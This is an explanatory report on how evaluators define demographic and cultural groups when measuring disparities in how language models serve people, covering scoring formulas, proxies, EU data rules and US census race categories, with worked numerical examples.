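# Defining demographic and cultural groups in tests of language model disparities

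## What a disparity evaluation measures and what a group is

A disparity evaluation compares how well an AI model serves or matches different groups of people. The models here are large language models, which learn to predict text from an enormous body of writing and can then answer questions and hold conversations. Developers train the model further in a second stage called alignment, which is meant to fit its behaviour to what people want. A model that has gone through this stage is called an aligned language model. In a common alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward.

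Annotators do not all prefer the same answers. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) describes a case in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats. A model that learns from the average learns to be direct, which suits the other 40% badly. More data would not help, because one answer cannot be both blunt and hedged, and any change that suits one group better suits the other worse.

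A model with information about its user can avoid part of this mismatch. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that a system with custom instructions and persistent memory can give different answers to different people. But a user who has told the model nothing gets the default behaviour, which will suit some people better than others. A disparity evaluation measures how that mismatch varies across groups.

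### Scoring people and comparing groups

Evaluators often save work by starting from an existing opinion survey, in which thousands of people have already answered multiple-choice questions and given their age, education, religion and so on. They put the same questions to the model. It is best to ask each question many times and keep the most frequent answer, since a model may answer differently between runs. They then score each respondent by how close that person's answers are to the model's, average the scores within each group, and compare the averages.

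The individual score used here is the one that Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, computed for respondents to the European Social Survey. For a person $p$ and a set of questions $Q$,

$$A_p = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{|a_{p,q} - a_{m,q}|}{R_q}\right)$$

where $a_{p,q}$ is the person's answer to question $q$, $a_{m,q}$ is the model's answer, and $R_q$ is the number of answer options. Take someone who answers three questions. On a five-option question she picks 2 and the model picks 4, which scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. On a ten-option question she picks 3 and the model 8, which scores 0.5. On a four-option question they agree, which scores 1. Her alignment score is the mean of the three, 0.70. The formula needs options that run in an order, and it assumes equal steps between them, so that moving from "agree" to "neutral" counts the same as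 moving from "agree" to "strongly agree".

Three further quantities follow from the individual scores. The score of a group $G$ is the mean over its members,

$$A_G = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{p \in G} A_p$$

A group's deviation is $A_G - A_P$, where $A_G$ is the group's mean score and $A_P$ is the mean score over the whole population. The gap is the best-served group's score minus the worst-served group's score.

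The measure uses each group's deviation from the population mean because models' overall scores differ for reasons unrelated to group disparities. A model that always chose the middle of a five-point scale, for example, could never score below 0.6, so it would seem to do fairly well with every group. Subtracting the population mean removes this overall level and lets an evaluator compare the group patterns of high-scoring and low-scoring models.

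The gap needs more care because it is a single number, with no information about which group is at either end. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 favoured concise answers, 20 detailed answers and 20 technical ones. A single reward model for all of them agreed with the best-matched group in 56.2% of comparisons and with the worst-matched in 40.3%, a gap of 15.9 percentage points. With a separate reward model for each cluster of preferences, the gap fell to 9.6 points. The group that had been best matched became the worst matched, even though its agreement rose from 56.2% to 63.5%.

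The paper presents the result as majorities crowding out minorities. With three groups of equal size, the simulation is poor evidence for that. It is a good reason to publish the group means along with the gap. (A gap can also shrink because the best-served group has lost ground, which nobody would count as a repair.)

### Other outcomes

Matching people's opinions is one way a model can serve them, and arguably not the most important one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes "quality-of-service harms", which are differences in how useful a model is to users from different sociodemographic groups. A model's answers could closely match a group's opinions and still be less useful to that group than to others.

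One alternative is to ask people which model they prefer. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom across 22 demographic strata and had them talk to two unnamed models at once and choose between them. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. These choices show how a group ranks the models but not how good it finds them, so two groups could rank all 28 models identically even if one found every model mediocre.

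Tests of answer quality come closer to measuring how well a model serves each group, because the questions have right answers. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that a model had answered correctly in Standard American English and asked them again in other varieties of English. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, GPT-4o-mini then got 95.2% right in Chicano English, and the much smaller Gemma 2B got 89.3%. Scores could only fall, because the test used only questions the model had already answered correctly, and some of the drop may be ordinary variation in a model's answers when a question is reworded. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) looked instead at traits of the user, and found that inaccurate answers, untruthful answers and refusals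 went disproportionately often to users with weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States.

Disparity evaluations can also measure cultural knowledge. For *CulturALL*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions. The best of the 2025 models they tested answered 44.48% correctly, but that score means little by itself because they removed every question that all their model settings could solve. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a result from another benchmark, BLEnD, in which models did well on questions about American culture and worse on questions about Ethiopian culture in Amharic. Both the topic and the language differ in that comparison.

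Tests of cultural knowledge also differ from surveys in that they average over questions about a country, not over people, and no individual has a score. Lin and colleagues define a culture group as the population of a single country or region, so nobody can later regroup their results by age or religion.

### Grouping schemes

The discussion so far has assumed a group $G$. Groups are defined by a grouping scheme, which is a rule that assigns labels to people. The scheme specifies which attributes count (such as religion), the categories within each attribute (such as Muslim, Protestant or none), and how a person is assigned a category, which might be by her own statement, her passport or the language she types in. Switching schemes changes the group averages because different people now share a label, even though the respondents' and the model's answers stay the same.

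Some schemes give each person exactly one label, so the group means, weighted by group size, add up to the population mean. Others give a person several labels, so that the same woman counts among Muslims, women and people under 30, and the weighted means no longer add up to the population mean. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) make this point in their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. They also note that an evaluator might test against the whole population, the country or region, or the demographic subgroup, and insist that these targets are different quantities even when they all come from one questionnaire.

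Their hypothetical example shows that a good overall match is not enough. Two equally large groups answer a question with two possible answers. In one group, 80% of people choose answer A; in the other, 20% do. A model that swaps these figures gets the overall share exactly right, at 50%, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

Much later work has followed the way two 2023 benchmarks grouped people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced OpinionQA, which used 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls to compare models with 60 demographic groups within the United States, defined by 12 attributes. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which used 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey to compare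 one of Anthropic's models with the population of each country. The model's answers were closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

Even the country whose answers are closest to a model's can still differ widely from it. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model assigned a probability of 1.35% to the economy, which 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose. Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that a national average leaves out disagreement within the country, and they called grouping people this way a simplifying assumption.

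Both benchmarks compare the model's spread of answers with the spread within a group, rather than scoring individuals, and this can change the result. Suppose half of a group answers 1 on a five-point scale and half answers 5. Whatever single answer the model gives, the mean individual score is 0.6, so the divided group looks underserved compared with a united group that agrees with the model. A model whose answers split evenly between 1 and 5 would match the divided group perfectly on the distributional measure. OpinionQA also uses a different divisor, the number of options minus one, which lets its score fall to 0. The individual formula above can't go below 0.2 on a five-option question, so gaps from the two formulas are not on the same scale.

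Researchers have since used the same formula in both traditions. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) applied OpinionQA's formula to 66 countries and regions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt, and they concluded that no model can align with every country at once. The traditions now differ mainly in how they label groups. An evaluation can find disparities only between the groups it labels, so one that sorts people only by country cannot find an underserved religion.

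### One population under three schemes

Suppose 800 people in two countries have answered a survey, and an evaluator has scored each person's alignment with the same model.

| | Religious | Secular | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 people, mean 0.50 | 300 people, mean 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Country B | 300 people, mean 0.58 | 100 people, mean 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Both countries | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.625 |

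If we first group them by country, country A's mean is (100 × 0.50 + 300 × 0.70) / 400 = 0.65, and country B's is (300 × 0.58 + 100 × 0.66) / 400 = 0.60. The gap is 0.05, and B is the underserved group.

If we group the same people by religion, the mean is (100 × 0.50 + 300 × 0.58) / 400 = 0.56 for religious people and (300 × 0.70 + 100 × 0.66) / 400 = 0.69 for secular people. The gap grows to 0.13, and the underserved group now has members in both countries.

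Dividing people by both attributes gives four cells. The worst served are the religious people of country A, at 0.50, which is 0.125 below the population mean. They live in the country that looked better served, but they make up only a quarter of its people, and the 300 secular people raise the national figure. An evaluator who compared only the countries would have sent help to B and missed them.

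The ranking of the countries depends on their mix of religious and secular people. Country B has three times as many religious people as A, and the model matches religious people worse in both countries. If each country had equal numbers of religious and secular people and every cell's score stayed the same, A would score 0.60 and B 0.62, reversing their order. Religion doesn't explain everything either, since religious people trail secular people by 0.20 in A but only 0.08 in B. Explaining why the model serves these people unequally would require both the country and religion labels.

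The gap between the best-served and worst-served cells is 0.20, the largest of the three. It had to be at least as large as the other two because a group's mean is an average over its cells. Splitting groups further can widen the gap or leave it unchanged, but never narrow it.

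## Deciding what the groups must show and how membership is known

Splitting people into smaller groups never narrows the gap between groups, so an evaluator who keeps adding attributes will eventually find a badly served group and may learn very little from it. It is better to decide beforehand what a difference between groups would mean. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) sets out the choices involved in a disaggregated evaluation, which reports results group by group.

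An evaluator first chooses whether to establish only that a disparity exists or also to find its cause, which takes far more information about each person. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face-recognition systems, the systems failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. But the time between the two photographs also differed between the groups, and that alone might explain the result.

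Barocas and colleagues also distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a stated hypothesis and try to rule out other explanations, from exploratory ones, which look for disparities worth following up. They consider most well-known evaluations exploratory. Most work on language models is probably exploratory too. Comparing 60 groups with the rest of the population at the usual 5% significance threshold should produce about three false alarms even if the model serves everybody equally.

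### Four purposes

One purpose is to detect unequal treatment of protected groups, those covered by discrimination law. The evaluator presents the same case for different people and checks whether the decision changes. This calls for attributes such as race, gender, age, religion and disability, whether or not they have much to do with people's opinions. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives a hospital example. A model predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, and the hospital gives extra care to those at high risk. If the model more often overlooks patients in one group who need readmission, that group misses out on extra care. Researchers call this an allocative harm because the system distributes something valuable unequally.

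An evaluator interested in quality of service asks how well the system works for the people using it, and looks at attributes that could make it work less well for them, such as dialect, fluency, education or disability. Race can matter too. Barocas and colleagues cite a test in which five commercial speech-recognition systems made far more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers. Both groups said the same words, so the researchers could be fairly sure that the errors came from how the systems processed sound and not from the speakers' vocabulary.

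In a test of whose opinions a model represents, the useful attributes are those that predict people's opinions on the subject. Religion probably predicts views on abortion better than gender does, and age may predict views on pensions better than either. Political affiliation often belongs in such a test even where discrimination law does not mention it.

Tests of cultural knowledge need groups that share practices, such as the people of a region or the followers of a religion. A test about festivals, for instance, must specify who celebrates them, and grouping people by age or income wouldn't help much.

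An evaluator who mixes these purposes can count a good answer as a fault. An answer that changes with the user's identity is evidence of bias in a test of unequal treatment, but it may be what the user needs in a test of cultural knowledge. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that gave Indian women advice on sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot lost marks on a medical benchmark partly because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States.

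Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model should answer a medical question the same way in every language. Anthropologists favoured adapting the answer, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. An evaluator has to decide for each question in a benchmark whether the answer should vary, because a drug works the same way everywhere but screening guidelines differ between countries.

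### Ways of establishing membership

Once an evaluator has chosen an attribute, someone has to determine who belongs to which category. The most direct way is to ask people to describe themselves in their own words. This respects how they see themselves, but it can produce hundreds of different answers, which the evaluator must then sort into groups large enough to compare. A fixed list avoids the sorting, at the price of making everyone choose from options that someone else wrote. (Official lists have further problems, which the next section takes up.)

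Other people can also assign the label, as when a government records a gender on an identity document or paid annotators label photographs. Barocas and colleagues point out that relying on an official record assumes the record is valid, and that asking people is especially important where their answer may conflict with the record, as with someone who does not identify with the gender recorded at birth. But evaluators often reuse existing data and cannot contact the people in it.

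Evaluators may infer membership from a name, a dialect or a style of writing. Barocas and colleagues object that the guess may be wrong, that it imposes a label nobody agreed to, and that it can suggest that everyone in a group shares the feature used to identify them. An annotator who relies on names, for example, would miss some Muslims and mislabel some people who are not Muslim.

Self-description isn't always the best choice, because discrimination often depends on what other people take someone to be. If a landlord turns a man away because he sounds foreign, how the man describes his own nationality makes no difference. Likewise, a language model usually has only the text it is given. To test how the model reacts to a dialect, we should group people by the dialect they write in. But measuring how well it serves an ethnic group requires knowing who belongs to that group, including members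 who write in the standard language.

### Identity in the way people write

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether models pick up identity from a conversation and change their answers accordingly. They took participants' identities from records instead of guessing them, using PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models that includes each participant's gender, ethnicity, age, religion and other characteristics.

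Kearney and colleagues placed a whole PRISM conversation before a new question, so that the question looked like the same user's next message. They tested every combination of conversation and question on two openly available models, Llama3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 32 billion. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, eligibility for US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The wording of each question never changed, and the right answer did not depend on who was asking. For each question, they used a statistical model to compare the answers given to different groups, and called the question "sensitive" to an identity if the difference from a reference group was significant at the 5% level.

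Llama3 answered a little under half of the medical questions differently for Black users than for white users. In some of the five areas, answers differed on more than half of the questions between Black and white users, or between women and men. For non-binary users, they differed on around 10 to 20%. Chance alone would make answers appear to differ on about 5% of questions, so it is unlikely to explain the higher figures.

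The average effects were often small, and the largest salary difference was just over $400. Some differences favoured groups that people might expect to be disadvantaged. For example, Llama3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. Both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for benefits, and older people were less likely to be advised to see a doctor than younger people with the same symptoms.

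The percentages are probably higher than they would be with ordinary questions, at least in medicine and law, where Kearney and colleagues selected the questions on which each model's answers were most uncertain. The design shows that something in the conversations changed the answers, but it does not identify what. It may not have been style, since some participants may have stated their identity outright, and groups may have talked about different things.

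The Black participants and the participants from Africa were mostly the same people, and Kearney and colleagues did not try to separate race from region. A reader who took "Black users" to mean Black Americans, a natural reading given the questions about US benefits and politics, would be drawing a conclusion about people who were mostly not in the data.

### European rules on sensitive data

Some attributes an evaluator might want are legally hard to use. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Age, gender, nationality and language are not special categories. European evaluators therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to use a person's country as a proxy for religion.

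The original AI Act let only providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

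The EU AI Act now sets strict conditions for this processing in *Article 4a*. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must control access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. For systems that are not high-risk, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. A test for unequal treatment meets that condition much more easily than a test of whose opinions a model matches. The article does not require testing of these other systems. It covers only providers and deployers, so an independent researcher would need a different legal basis.

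Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that civil society groups feared the extension would broaden the collection of sensitive data. A separate proposal would add an exception for developing and operating AI to the General Data Protection Regulation. This proposal is not yet law. The member states have agreed their position, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own.

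### Proxies for culture

A proxy is a recorded label that an evaluator uses in place of something the data do not record. An evaluator might use nationality in place of religion, for example, but proxies in this field most often stand for culture. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, reviewed 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined culture, so they had to infer what each paper meant by it from the paper's data.

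They sort the proxies into demographic ones, which identify people by region, language, religion and so on, and semantic ones, which identify a subject on which cultures differ, such as food, kinship or values. Most studies involve both. For example, a test about the festivals of Indonesia uses a country to identify the people and festivals to identify the subject. Region was the demographic proxy in 37 of the 90 papers, language in 35, and both together in 17. Of the 55 papers that used a semantic proxy, 25 covered emotions and values. So when an evaluation reports that a model is worse at some culture, the evidence is often about how a country's residents answered a survey.

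Adilazuarda and colleagues accept proxies for culture because nobody has a practical definition to replace them, but they ask researchers to say which proxies they are using. Bui and colleagues explain that language remains a common proxy because every prompt is in some language, while the user's health system or beliefs are usually missing. Yet a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid or a health worker in rural Oaxaca.

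### How a proxy shrinks a gap

Suppose that a model's score for a person depends only on whether she has some trait. People with the trait score $s_1$ on average and people without it score $s_0$, so the true gap is $s_0 - s_1$. The evaluator has no record of the trait and compares two labelled groups instead. A share $p$ of group 1 has the trait, and a share $q$ of group 2. The group means are

$$A_1 = p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0 \qquad A_2 = q\,s_1 + (1-q)\,s_0$$

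and subtracting one from the other gives

$$A_2 - A_1 = (p - q)(s_0 - s_1)$$

The observed gap is the true gap multiplied by $p - q$. Suppose religious people score 0.50 and secular people 0.70, and that 80% of one country is religious ($p = 0.8$) and 30% of another ($q = 0.3$). The first country's mean is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.54, and the second's is 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.64. The true gap is 0.20, but the observed gap is 0.10. If both countries were equally religious, the observed gap would be zero, whatever the true gap.

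An evaluator who knows $p$ and $q$ from another source can recover the true gap by dividing the observed gap by their difference. This works reasonably well when the difference is large, but when it is only 0.1, the division makes any error in the observed gap ten times larger.

The same arithmetic applies to inferred labels. If 90% of the people a tool labels Muslim based on their names are Muslim, and 10% of the people it labels non-Muslim are also Muslim, the measured gap will be 80% of the true gap. The arithmetic may also apply to the salary result. Suppose, for illustration, that the models respond only to certain phrases that 30% of one group and 10% of another use. An average difference of $400 between the groups would then mean a difference of $2,000 for the people who use those phrases.

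This assumes that the label has no effect of its own on scores, but it often will. Suppose the model also has little information about the more religious country, so everyone there scores 0.05 lower. The observed gap between the countries becomes 0.15, and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.30, which overstates the religious gap by half. If living there instead raised everyone's score by 0.10, the two effects would cancel and the countries would look equally well served.

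The formula also fails when the trait matters more in one group than in the other. Among the 800 people in the earlier example, three-quarters of those in country B and one-quarter of those in country A are religious, and the gap between religious and non-religious people across both countries is 0.13. The formula predicts a gap of 0.065 between the countries, but the actual gap was 0.05 because the model matched religious people in A worse than religious people in B. Names and dialects are especially likely to break the assumption, since they appear in the model's input and may affect its output whatever the person's background.

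### Whether to accept an attribute

Caste is a useful attribute to test because most evaluations omit it. Adilazuarda and colleagues put this down to the field's reliance on Western debates about diversity, which rarely discuss caste.

The attribute used to define groups should be relevant to the test's purpose. Caste is clearly relevant to a test of unequal treatment in India. Adilazuarda and colleagues cite a study that found significant bias in conversations models wrote between characters of different castes. For a test of knowledge about regional cooking, region might be a better choice.

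Group membership has to be measurable. If the data contain no record of caste, a surname may give a rough indication, but the evaluator needs some estimate of how often that guess is right. Without one, a small gap between castes could mean either that the model treats them alike or that the labels are inaccurate.

The people a label describes should recognise it. An evaluator can check this by asking some of them to describe themselves before showing them the list of labels. Some may use a much narrower term than the listed one, and others may reject being classified by caste at all. Barocas and colleagues add that people may not want the evaluation done, since a dataset that records group membership can itself be used to harm them. If many people object, the evaluator has a reason to drop the attribute even if it passes every other check.

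Finally, each category needs enough people. Herlihy and colleagues worked with records of 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 were female, 620 were female and over 80, and only 6 were female, over 80 and Hispanic. If individual alignment scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the mean for the 620 would be accurate to within about 0.01, and the mean for the 6 to within 0.12 at best. Evaluators often leave such small groups out or merge them into "other", which hides how the model serves them. Statistical methods can help by using data from related groups, but a poor proxy makes the shortage worse. A label that halves the measured gap between groups requires four times as many respondents to detect it, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

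## Using census-style demographic categories

An evaluator who needs a fixed list of groups will usually borrow one from a national census. This saves work, and it also brings population figures. A census shows what share of the population belongs to each group, so the evaluator can correct a lopsided sample by giving each respondent in group $g$ a weight:

$$w_g = \frac{\text{share of the population in group } g}{\text{share of the sample in group } g}$$

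If a group makes up 12% of the population but only 6% of the sample, weighting counts each of its members twice. This corrects the population mean, which would otherwise lean towards the people most willing to answer surveys, but leaves the group's own mean score unchanged. Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, reports that Paul Starr, coeditor of the magazine *The American Prospect*, warned that most government and private surveys in the United States would have a weaker benchmark without census figures on race.

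The availability of such figures also affects which countries evaluators study closely. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) could buy samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender only for the United Kingdom and the United States. Community Alignment, a preference dataset covering five countries, matched its samples on race in the United States but not in the other four countries.

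Official categories also make it easier to compare results across evaluations that use the same list. They matter legally too. For nearly 60 years, US employers with 100 or more staff have filed a yearly count of their workers by job category, race or ethnicity, and sex. Someone testing a hiring model can use the same categories to check whether the model would change those counts.

That data source may soon disappear. In November 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which collects the counts, sent the White House a final rule to end them, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). The commission is also withdrawing its guidance on identifying hiring procedures that disadvantage a group. But employers' liability for such procedures comes from the Civil Rights Act itself, as National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding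 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) points out, so the categories still matter in court.

### The US standard from 1977 to 2024

The racial categories in English-language evaluations mostly resemble those of Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, the US government's standard for data on race and ethnicity. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which coordinates federal statistics, wrote it in 1977, largely because agencies had new duties to enforce civil rights law.

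The 1977 version of Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 had four racial categories: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White. A separate ethnic category recorded whether someone was of Hispanic origin. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) notes that people of mixed background went into whichever category best reflected how their community recognised them. The 1997 revision made self-identification the preferred method and allowed people to choose more than one race. It also separated Pacific Islanders from Asians.

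Separate questions for race and Hispanic ethnicity worked badly for many Hispanic people. In its notice announcing the next revision, OMB (2024) reported that 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino in the 2020 census, over 23 million people, either gave no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone.

The 2024 revision replaced the two questions with one, which asks for a person's "race and/or ethnicity" and allows several answers. The question has seven main categories: White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and Middle Eastern or North African. One category is enough, so someone who ticks "Hispanic or Latino" need not choose anything else. The Middle Eastern or North African category is new, and earlier versions counted people in this group as White.

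OMB relied heavily on a 2015 Census Bureau experiment covering 1.2 million homes, in which a combined race and ethnicity question greatly reduced the number of Hispanic people choosing "Some Other Race". Some commenters feared that Afro-Latino people would tick only "Hispanic or Latino" and so not be counted as Black. The experiment found no significant difference in the number of Afro-Latino people between the combined question and separate questions. In follow-up interviews, though, about half of the Afro-Latino participants ticked only the Hispanic box, after ticking both boxes when they were recruited. OMB listed the problem for further research.

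Small changes in wording can also affect how people answer. The government's working group wanted to add a note telling people that they could report more than one group. In tests, the note considerably reduced the number of people who reported more than one, and OMB left it out.

### The standard in late 2026

The 2024 standard is still in force, but few of the figures an evaluator would use as a benchmark follow it yet. Agencies originally had until March 2029 to adopt it. OMB moved the deadline to 28 September 2029, according to Texas Public Radio's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, though the Congressional Research Service's April 2026 summary still gives the earlier date. In December 2025 the government's chief statistician disclosed that the Trump administration was reviewing the standard, according to NPR's *Trump official signals potential rollback of changes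 to census racial categories* (2025). OMB later gave agencies until March 2027 to submit plans for adopting it.

In May 2026 the Census Bureau abandoned its plan to use the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey, its largest survey. It will keep the 1997 categories, the news site Talking Points Memo reported.

The bureau went further in September and proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census. Every census since 1790 has recorded race in some form. Officials argue in the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) that race is immaterial to the purpose of the count, which is to divide House seats among the states. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the bureau could draw on government records instead. The bureau has not said whether those records would replace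 people's own answers. If they did, evaluators would be comparing people's self-descriptions with population figures based on labels that officials had assigned.

Most recently, a draft of the final rule, described in Talking Points Memo's *The Census Bureau’s Eyebrow-Raising Justification for Sweeping 2030 Changes*, keeps the ban on race and ethnicity questions in the census but lets other surveys ask them. This exception is only a limited safeguard, because the American Community Survey reaches only a sample of the population and relies on the census to turn its answers into national estimates.

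An evaluator planning a new survey should probably ask the 2024 question with its detailed boxes. The evaluator can then count someone who ticks "Lebanese" as Middle Eastern in one analysis and as White in another that has to match older figures. If the survey records only "White", the evaluator can't later tell which respondents are Middle Eastern. Converting the new answers to the older categories is imperfect, because a person who ticks only "Hispanic or Latino" has given no race to compare with the 1997 data.

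### One group, 3.1 or 5.2 million people

Government surveys in the United States have no Middle Eastern or North African category, so nobody knows exactly how many people in the country belong to that group. Pew Research Center estimated the number for 2024 by counting people who reported such ancestry, then adding those who qualified in some other way.

| Characteristic | People added | Running total |
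|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | 3,095,000 | 3,095,000 |
| Birthplace | 621,000 | 3,716,000 |
| Language spoken at home | 485,000 | 4,201,000 |
| Race | 279,000 | 4,481,000 |
| Living with a parent or grandparent who qualifies | 717,000 | 5,197,000 |

The largest estimate is 68% higher than the smallest. The estimates range from 0.9% to 1.5% of the population, so a representative survey of 1,000 people would include between 9 and 15 members of the group. If the survey included exactly 10, the evaluator would have to weight each by 0.9 under the narrow definition and 1.5 under the broad one.

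The choice of definition may affect the group's alignment score as well as its size. Ancestry covers people who report a Middle Eastern or North African origin themselves, while the last row adds people who report none of these characteristics but live with someone who does. If the added people's views are closer to those of the general population, a broad definition would make the group look better served.

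Letting people choose the category themselves gives yet another group. In the 2015 experiment, 76% of the people whom the Census Bureau counted as Middle Eastern or North African chose that category when it was offered. The figure was 99% among Yemenis, 69% among Lebanese and 39% among Israelis. The experiment also helped to determine whom the category covers. Only 12.6% of Armenians and none of the Somalis chose it, and OMB left both groups out of its examples of the category, although some commenters had asked it to include them.

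The 1997 standard counts people of Middle Eastern origin as White, which can hide a disparity. Suppose a survey has 1,000 respondents labelled White, of whom 25 are of Middle Eastern origin. If those 25 have a mean alignment score of 0.55 and the other 975 average 0.65, the mean for the whole category is 0.6475. The gap of 0.10 between the two groups lowers the category's mean by only 0.0025, which is too little to notice.

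With a separate box, the gap would be just large enough to detect. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the mean for 25 people has a margin of error of about 0.06. If only 76% of them tick the box, the evaluator has 19 people and the margin rises to about 0.07.

### From answers to groups

Evaluators use recoding rules to turn the boxes respondents tick into the groups in a table of scores, but they seldom describe these rules in full. The rule for people who tick several boxes usually matters most. Suppose that in a survey with a population mean of 0.63, 160 people tick "Black". Of these, 100 tick nothing else and average 0.62, 20 also tick "Hispanic" and average 0.52, and the remaining 40 also tick "White" and average 0.55.

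| Rule | Who counts as Black | People | Mean score | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone or in combination | Everyone who ticked "Black" | 160 | 0.59 | −0.04 |
| "Hispanic" overrides race | Those who did not also tick "Hispanic" | 140 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| One category only | Those who ticked nothing else | 100 | 0.62 | −0.01 |

Depending on the rule, the group's score from the same answers is either 0.04 or only 0.01 below the population mean. An evaluator using the last rule could easily conclude that the model serves Black people about as well as everyone else.

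The second rule has a long history in the United States. OMB notes that most civil rights reporting counts people who choose "Hispanic" as Hispanic, whatever race they give, and reports race only for everyone else. The standard never required this, and the 2024 revision prohibits it, since agencies may no longer apply different rules to different categories in the same table. An evaluator who finds a column headed "Black, non-Hispanic" in an existing dataset should assume that the data already follow the second rule.

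Under the third rule, the other 60 people often go into a single multiracial category. Their mean is 0.54, but if the category also contains 60 people with other combinations who average 0.66, its overall mean is 0.60, which hides how poorly the worst-served people in the survey are served. OMB warns that more than half of American Indians and Alaska Natives, and of Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, may end up in such a category. It tells agencies to use a multiracial category only alongside another method, such as counting people in every category they chose or listing the common combinations separately.

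Recoding can also produce a false trend. The share of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020, but Contreras notes that the Census Bureau itself attributes a substantial part of the increase to better question design, coding and processing. If an evaluator compared a model's scores for multiracial people using one survey from before the change and one from after, some of any difference would come from changes in who was counted as multiracial.

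"Other" can mean a box that people tick or a category that researchers create afterwards for groups too small to report separately, and the two are easy to confuse. The census and the American Community Survey offer "Some Other Race" because Congress requires it, but other federal surveys generally are not allowed to. The same person could therefore be "Other" in one dataset and have no recorded race in another.

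Some people don't answer the demographic question. An evaluator can drop them, keep them as a separate group or guess their category from other information. Evaluators usually drop them, which assumes that they resemble the people who answered. Suppose 60 members of a group give their category and have a mean score of 0.60, while another 30 leave the question blank and have a mean score of 0.50. An evaluator who drops those 30 reports 0.60 for the group, but its true mean is about 0.57.

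The evaluator cannot see which group these 30 people belong to, but has their answers to the other questions and therefore their alignment scores. The evaluator can quickly compare the mean score of everyone who left the question blank with the mean of everyone else to see whether dropping the non-respondents is safe. Non-response rates also depend on the form. Federal surveys may not offer "prefer not to respond" as an option, while PRISM always did.

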